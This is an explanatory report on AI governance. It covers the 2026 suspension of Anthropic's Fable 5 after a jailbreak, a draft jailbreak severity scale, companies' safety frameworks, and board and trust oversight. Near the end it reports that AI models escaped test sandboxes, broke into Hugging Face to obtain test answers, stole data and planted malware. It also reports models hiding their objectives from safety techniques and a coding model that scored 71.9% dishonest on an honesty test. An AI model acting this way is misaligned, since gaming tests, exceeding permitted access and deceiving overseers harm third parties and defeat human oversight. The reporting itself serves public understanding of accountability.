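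If this is right, almost everything attackers lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn was available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

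Sacks, by contrast, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic had also made its own case harder to believe by warning for two months that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, then saying that a jailbreak of one was harmless. Mishcon de Reya thought both claims might be partly true but that neither could be a complete account. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports harsher criticism from the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had in effect written the government's legal case by marketing its product as a munition.

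The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak reached only a small part of what the model can do. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It says Amazon's technique got only into this "safety margin". Officials could hardly have confirmed that in one day, which is a reason for a short pause. It is much less clear why they needed to stop all foreign use for more than two weeks.

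### The return and its price

Mythos 5 came back first. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement. Anthropic restored the model to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption avoided having to check each user's nationality, but it did not help businesses that used Fable 5.

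The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform and apps first. It promised customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. Firms that had bought Fable 5 through a cloud provider therefore had to either wait longer than direct customers or open an account with Anthropic.

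Subscribers also faced changing terms. Anthropic first said that Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans would include Fable 5 until 7 July, for up to half of their weekly usage limits, and that subscribers would then have to pay for it with usage credits. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reports that, following complaints, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July hours before the deadline. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) says the period ended on 19 July, when the company gave Pro subscribers and standard Team seats some free credits. According to McCann, standard Enterprise seats had no free allowance even in early July, and Fable 5 did not work for accounts without credits enabled.

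Fable 5 also returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had worked with the government to train. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms to expect. If the new classifier wrongly blocked one more coding request in every hundred, a software firm sending 10,000 requests a day would get 100 more answers a day from the older model. This would be a nuisance for a programmer, who can read the notice and rephrase the request, but a bigger problem for an automated system tested only with Fable 5, because some of its steps would run on a different model.

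Customers had little say in this trade-off. They face false alarms from a classifier meant to fix a weakness that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier, and the false alarms may still be worth accepting to get the rest of the model back.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below it.

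The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0, and the scoring stops there. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been dangerous, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today.

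Based on Anthropic's own findings, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0. The scale calls for some caution because Anthropic wrote it and has just had a model withdrawn over a finding of this kind. But the principle is sound, because withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can use another. The draft also lets reviewers raise a score when the formula understates the danger, but not lower it.

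The scale would help businesses most if the government agreed which levels could justify withdrawing a model. Customers could then tell whether a newly reported jailbreak might interrupt their service. Anthropic has said it will use the scale to decide how strongly to respond, but the government has no duty to follow it.

### Judging the government and Anthropic separately

The government gave Anthropic too little notice. According to Anthropic's source, the company got 90 minutes and then an order that took effect immediately. Anthropic could have warned its business customers at 1pm, nearly nine hours before the cut-off, but it still hoped to avoid the order, and a warning might have made customers rush to switch unnecessarily. After 5:21pm it could give little more notice, because it might breach the order if any foreign customer was still using the model. Forrester's *Total Recall* points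 out that the law may bar a supplier from giving notice, so in another case Anthropic might be unable to warn anyone.

Anthropic did much better at giving reasons. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, told customers about the order, explained what Anthropic understood the government's concern to be and apologised. The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

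Anthropic had no clear route of appeal, though it could apply for licences or negotiate. Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, and the controls had no end date. Customers had even less recourse, because Anthropic agreed with them and still couldn't restore the model.

Anthropic's refunds and credits fell far short of compensating a business that had to rebuild a product. The government, whose order caused the interruption, does not appear to have given customers anything.

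According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it could not review the order independently. A court could have done so through Legion's lawsuit, but that began 11 days after the shutdown, and most small customers could not afford to sue the federal government.

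Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Better contracts with Anthropic would not replace such a law, because they could only settle who pays when customers have to switch. Even if Anthropic had promised every customer a year's notice and an independent appeal, it could not lawfully have kept Fable 5 available to foreign users on 12 June.

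## Do published safety frameworks bind the companies that write them?

A developer writes its own safety framework, judges its own compliance and can change the framework when it chooses. Frameworks still affect which safeguards a new model gets, but business customers can learn little from them about when a model will be released or how long they can keep using it.

### From a threshold to a release

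Most frameworks have the same main parts. A capability threshold describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, and tests show whether a particular model can do it. If it can, the developer has to add safeguards, and someone at the company decides whether they are good enough to go ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A new model goes through roughly these steps:

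1. Anthropic's specialists gather evidence on how much the model would help such people. The policy sets no test or pass mark, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle the question.
2. If the model reaches the threshold, Anthropic applies protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard. These include safety classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model.
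3. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves or rejects the release on the basis of the risk assessment. The officer and the chief executive have the final say on whether that assessment is adequate.
4. Anthropic publishes a system card with the model. It also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, with some passages removed.

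Anthropic can still release this model after it crosses the threshold, but a vaccine company waiting for it will probably find that the classifiers block some of its legitimate questions about viruses until Anthropic exempts it. The regional insurer from the earlier example would not notice any difference.

Other thresholds are much harder to apply. Anthropic's models meet its threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods over a given period, for a ninefold gain. At double the speed, they would make two such gains in the same period, or 81-fold in total.

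No one can measure that figure directly. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice.

### Five frameworks compared

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. The table uses those versions, except for Anthropic's. The entries on xAI's limit and Google's retesting rule come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such promises.

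| Company | What triggers action | What the company says it will do | Where it keeps discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Does not promise to meet its stricter industry-wide recommendations alone |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Add safeguards before release if High, and during development if Critical | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system |
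| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Reduce the risk and write a case that the model is safe | Judges whether an update is big enough to need new tests |
| Meta | A "critical" risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Stop development | Counts only what the model would "uniquely enable" |
| xAI | A model lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Not release the model | Decides which models the limit covers |

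All five companies decide for themselves whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision and may accept that risk (Samadi, 2026, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*). Google DeepMind's process also ends with someone formally accepting the remaining risk. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway.

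The companies also control the text of their frameworks, and all twelve that METR compared provide for updating them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with no role for customers.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its safety framework on or before the day it takes effect, so customers may get no advance notice. It gave them 35 days to prepare for its latest usage policy. The difference makes some sense, because customers have to follow the usage policy, while only Anthropic has to follow the framework. But if a bank cited the framework in its own risk assessment, a new version could make that assessment out of date without warning.

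OpenAI's customers got a vaguer warning in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI had found that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

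The exceptions vary more. Meta's is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of a threshold. If a rival's model already helps people carry out a particular attack, Meta's model arguably does not "uniquely enable" that attack, even if Meta's model is just as dangerous.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic publicly committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The company had promised since the first version in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

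Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and it replaced that policy the same day. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also stopped listing the specific controls that more capable future models would need, and instead says a developer should make a strong argument that its safeguards are adequate.

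Gallagher is largely right that Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause, but the current text still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated research). If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own as needed to contain the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, it must delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

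The policy doesn't require a delay in the situation Anthropic seems to consider most likely, where it has several close rivals and some are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but a customer can't base plans on that.

Anthropic says competition is the main reason for the change. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

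Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher reports that he said the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that a model lacked a dangerous ability, because admitting that it had one would have forced a costly slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

At the same time, Anthropic added requirements to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, although it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

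Anthropic had changed the policy before. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the old interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Not all the changes weakened the policy. In April, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent changes, so a customer can at least see what changed.

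### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that, on its release, critics objected to a line saying the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's announcement sets conditions for making this adjustment. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

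These conditions are better than an unlimited exception, and a public acknowledgement would be useful to customers. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A customer also can't predict when OpenAI will use the exception, because that depends on what another company releases.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute over its existing rules. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as High in cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its users' or developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

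The framework's general rule, as METR quotes it, requires any system that crosses the High threshold to have "robust and effective safeguards" before release. It makes no exception for models that can't work alone for long, which favours Gallagher's reading. But it refers to safeguards against the "associated" risk, so OpenAI could argue that a risk from independent action isn't associated with hacking ability alone. No outside body had the power to settle the question before the model went on sale.

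### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI set a limit that anybody could check. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher.

xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. There is some logic to this, because a programmer who asks for a sorting function isn't asking for the model's opinions. But a coding model often works through many steps without supervision and reports what it has done. If it tells a programmer that it ran the tests when it didn't, the programmer may ship broken software.

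The framework's opening gives xAI some legal protection. As quoted by METR, it describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which doesn't clearly commit the company to using them every time. Still, a customer who read about a 50% limit could not have guessed that it excluded coding models. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just within the limit.

Google had a similar dispute about which model its tests covered. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

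When the Midas Project asked about this, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If she is right, a business that checked the published tests before using Deep Think spent a week relying on tests of a different model.

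### What outside comparisons measure

In its comparison, METR checked each framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for the model's weights and conditions for stopping a release. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. xAI's had six; it lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a timetable for testing.

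The count shows whether a framework covers a subject, but not how strict the rule is or whether the company obeys it. xAI got credit for its conditions for stopping a release, although it had already released Grok Code Fast 1. Anthropic's score of nine was for its 2025 policy, before the company gave up its general commitment to pause.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It concluded that the frameworks' effectiveness was still uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were limited.

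### What a customer can infer about next year

A framework is most useful for predicting which kinds of work will face extra safeguards. A company that works with dangerous viruses can expect classifiers on almost any leading model and should allow time to request exemptions. Security firms also have good reason to expect restrictions from OpenAI, because cybersecurity is one of the three main categories in its framework.

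Anthropic's framework would have done little to help those firms foresee the two most important changes to Claude access in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and the government restricted Fable 5 because of the models' hacking ability, but none of the framework's four current thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

Frameworks are also poor guides to timing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows people's intentions and values). The delay could grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei described the decision as proactive and said no safety or security incident had caused it.

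Even a close reader of Anthropic's official documents might not have expected the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's share prospectus that it would accept outside evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The chief executive still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), so a delay of six weeks may not contradict the prospectus. But it could easily upset a customer's plans. A software company that had promised its clients a product built on the next Claude model by spring now has to guess how long the delay will last.

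Safety frameworks mainly cover new models and new dangers. They don't commit developers to keeping old models available, so a developer can follow its framework fully and still retire a model that a customer depends on. To know how long a model will be available, the customer needs the retirement dates and the contract.

Risk Reports may provide a few better clues. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report and notes on how it covers unreleased models. A customer who reads each report will learn about changes in Anthropic's thinking, though often some weeks after they take effect.

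### Could a customer rely on a framework in court?

Anthropic's customers would find it difficult to claim breach of contract, because its framework is not part of their contract. OpenAI's customers could try to use the May 2025 warranty about documentation, but this would probably fail too, because the warranty is about how the service performs and the framework mostly describes how OpenAI manages risk.

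A customer might do better with a claim for misrepresentation, meaning that a false statement persuaded it to sign. Courts usually treat statements about existing facts differently from statements about the future. If a developer falsely said it had tested a model for a particular danger, and a hospital bought the model because of that statement, the hospital could have a serious claim. If the developer said it would keep its safeguards at a certain level and later changed its mind, the hospital would generally have to show that the developer never intended to keep them there.

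System cards and Risk Reports are better evidence than frameworks because they describe what the developer has already done. California courts can enforce a clear promise that somebody reasonably relied on, even if it isn't in a contract. Anthropic has made such a claim difficult by calling its policy a "living document" and saying repeatedly that it cannot make guarantees.

The customer would also have to prove a loss, and the promises in a framework are mostly to hold models back. When xAI released a model that seemed to exceed the company's limit on dishonesty, customers who wanted the model got it. A business would have a claim only if the model's dishonesty had cost it money. A customer that lost access because a developer followed its framework would have no grounds for complaint under that framework.

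Laws in California, New York and the EU now give some frameworks legal force, but Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with those laws. Anthropic says in its voluntary policy that it addresses such laws elsewhere, and Gallagher considers the company's legal document much thinner than the voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A customer that values one of those practices should therefore ask for it in the contract, or at least ask for notice if the developer drops it.

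### Should the commitments be able to change?

Developers have good reasons not to commit to the same rules for years. Anthropic's first policy treated a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason to put stronger safeguards on a model. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this level didn't justify them, and used it to trigger more tests instead. It had also planned to show that models fell short of dangerous thresholds by a fixed margin, but found that its methods couldn't measure the margin with confidence. Keeping either rule would have made the policy stricter but improved safety little.

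Softer goals can also produce results. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its public reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this target on 6 October 2026. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure that strict rules create, a modest promise with honest tests may protect the public better than a strict one that tempts a company to play down what it finds.

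The February 2026 rewrite is harder to defend on these grounds, because Anthropic's main reason for it was what competitors might do, not new evidence that its models were safer than it had thought. Its argument about competition may still be correct, but customers have to watch Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic to know which safeguards it will keep.

New evidence also doesn't explain the lack of notice. A developer could tighten its framework immediately when it discovers a danger, but give 30 days' notice before loosening it. Under that rule, Anthropic's February changes would have taken effect on 26 March, and the bank that cited the old policy would have had a month to revise its risk assessment.

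## Who inside or outside an AI company can check its release decisions?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a body above management that could intervene in a release, but there is no public record of either body stopping one. At Google, Meta and xAI, only ordinary directors and shareholders have that power. Outsiders mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. In 2026, even the developers missed some serious failures for months.

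### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and can remove or sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh other interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

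Customers are presumably among the people affected, but they can't enforce this duty. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the corporate form allows directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. Only shareholders can sue, and in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less.

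Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A large customer can now qualify to sue by buying $2 million of shares rather than a 2% stake. That stake would have cost over $1.6 billion, because the whole company was worth more than the amount it raised. The customer would probably lose a case about a withdrawn model, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

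Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years. Anthropic (2026) plans to do this annually and in public. In the foreword to its 2026 report, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". But Anthropic assesses itself in the report, under five headings it chose, and the only other contribution is a closing commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

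### Anthropic's trust

The trust holds Class T shares, a special class that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs was appointed that October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

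The trust has no general veto over releases. It gets advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), but Anthropic's management can approve a model without a board vote. The company's safety framework requires the trust's approval only when Anthropic relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models. Otherwise, trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That might work if the trustees had several weeks, but probably not if they had only the night before a launch.

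When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Price rises, model retirements and most suspensions would fall into those categories.

Vacancies have also weakened the trust. In August 2026 it had three members instead of its usual five (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had just left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, but trustees are less independent if they can take jobs at the company they supervise.

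The board also had a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats as of early October. Common shareholders had elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors had elected one. The trust controlled the other four seats but had filled only three. If the trust's three directors had voted against a release and the other three for it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling its fourth seat.

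When Anthropic went public, its seven founders got shares carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors that the trust doesn't choose. Weinberg and Pau report that Amodei owns about 2% of the company, and he has said the founders own roughly equal amounts, so the seven together own about 14%. In 2023, Anthropic had already given a large enough majority of shareholders the power to change the trust's powers without the trust's consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

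The founders' control may benefit customers if outside shareholders want Anthropic to rush out a risky model, because the founders can refuse. But if the founders themselves want to rush, the main obstacle is the trust, which they can remove with only the employees' support.

### OpenAI's foundation

Before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit board controlled the business and had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board could not run the company without them. The board took Altman back, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2026).

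Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models, and it can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's rules would allow, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the foundation as a charity and made the committee's role a condition of accepting the restructuring, so a public official can insist that the safety body keep its powers, unlike at Anthropic.

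Most of the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the committee is less separate from the company than it may seem. No veto has been made public, but the committee may still have had influence, because a private warning could delay a launch without anyone outside hearing of it.

### Ordinary control at Google, Meta and xAI

The other three developers have no comparable body:

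| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Special body that can affect releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust, mostly through the board |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, whose founders have long held about half of the votes | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half of the votes | None |
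| xAI | Shareholders of its parent, SpaceX, where Elon Musk has extra voting power | None |

Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares, according to Weinberg and Pau. If he wants to release a model, other shareholders can object or sell their shares, but they can't outvote him.

These differences may matter little in practice. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She finds that all three present AI as too important to leave to purely commercial incentives but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". In her view, the cost of training and running models forces them to keep raising money, whatever their legal form.

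Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a counterexample to Lévesque's claim that financial interest always wins. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale presumably also cost Anthropic revenue. But Anthropic's executives appear to have made both decisions themselves, and there is no sign the trust had to force them. Lévesque's doubts about corporate form therefore hold up better than her claim about financial interest.

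### Invited tests, government tests and audits

Outsiders can examine a developer in several ways, not all of which are audits. The most common is a test by invitation, in which the developer chooses a specialist group, decides what it may see and for how long, and remains free to release the model whatever the result. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that developers hire such evaluators to test the final product. Testing the product can show that a model helped with a cyberattack, but not that an executive ignored an engineer's warning about it.

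Government testing is more independent but, in the US, still largely voluntary. Shortly before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the White House issued an executive order under which developers may give the government limited access to certain models for a short period before release. The government then tests them for dangers to national security and cybersecurity. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises. The organisation favours independent self-regulation by industry over either voluntary review or regulation alone.

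Customers may also hear the results only from the developer. A bank deciding whether to use Fable 5 again after its withdrawal had to rely on Anthropic's summary of what government researchers thought of the safeguards.

A true audit requires an auditor that has access to the company's records and staff as well as its models, does not depend on the company's approval, and publishes its opinion even when it is unfavourable. A financial auditor who finds that a company has overstated its profits can refuse to approve the accounts, and investors will see the refusal.

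According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work within the company, which may go part of the way towards an outside check on its release decisions. These evaluators could see much more than a group that gets a finished model for a few days. Their value to customers will depend on whether they can publish disagreements with Anthropic without its permission.

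### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, one already public, had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and that OpenAI says it noticed too.

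OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. Freedman and Hadfield report that Anthropic found a contractor's mistake had given a test environment internet access some months before, and that its models had then got into three other companies' systems. The models stole data from one company and planted malware in another. Nobody detected this at the time.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents, confirmed what happened or required the companies to disclose them. That may be slightly too strong, because California and the EU require developers to report some serious incidents. But a duty to report would not have helped during the months when Anthropic didn't know what had happened. And Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

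If the regional insurer's software vendor had been the company with the malware, the program that handles claims letters might have run on a compromised system for months. The insurer could not have learned this from Anthropic's system card or from an outside test of the finished model. Someone, such as an auditor, would have had to check whether the testing environment was cut off from the internet or search the logs for connections that should not have existed.

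Kierans and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, with broad permissions, while outside regulators can't see them. Checks that begin shortly before a public release miss this earlier use.

### What developers tell their shareholders

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks in a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, and investors can sue if a material statement in it is false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not confirm that the document is accurate. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026.

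Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business. Several of these threats are relevant to release decisions. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to make later models safe. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result", which would weaken the measurements that executives rely on when they decide on a release.

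Anthropic also warns that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. The company's insurance therefore might not pay for a customer's losses from such an incident.

The section on the Pentagon is more immediately useful to customers. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A business negotiating with Anthropic can cite that warning when it asks for better terms.

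Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The length of the risk section doesn't show who is right, because companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of. A long list makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't warned, but it gives customers little idea of how likely each event is or when it might happen.

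Securities law protects investors, so a company generally has to disclose what would matter to them. Lévesque cites an amended filing in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A customer that spends $100,000 a month would have contributed less than 0.003% of that. Anthropic could suspend that customer by mistake and bankrupt it without having to tell investors. Investors would expect to hear about the withdrawal of a leading model, but customers would already have lost access to it by then.

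OpenAI has confidentially filed for a share offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Companies that file this way must publish the document before marketing the shares to investors. Until then, customers can't compare OpenAI's account of its risks with Anthropic's.

### Two proposals for outside verification

Kierans and colleagues want outsiders to audit how developers make safety decisions as well as the models themselves. Taken together, their recommendations would work roughly like this:

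1. The developer records its safety decisions, including the trade-offs and its reasons, and shows that people supervise any automated development.
2. An independent auditor checks those records and the way the company manages risk.
3. A federal body certifies developers that meet the standard.
4. Certified developers get a legal limit on their liability, which gives them a reason to take part.

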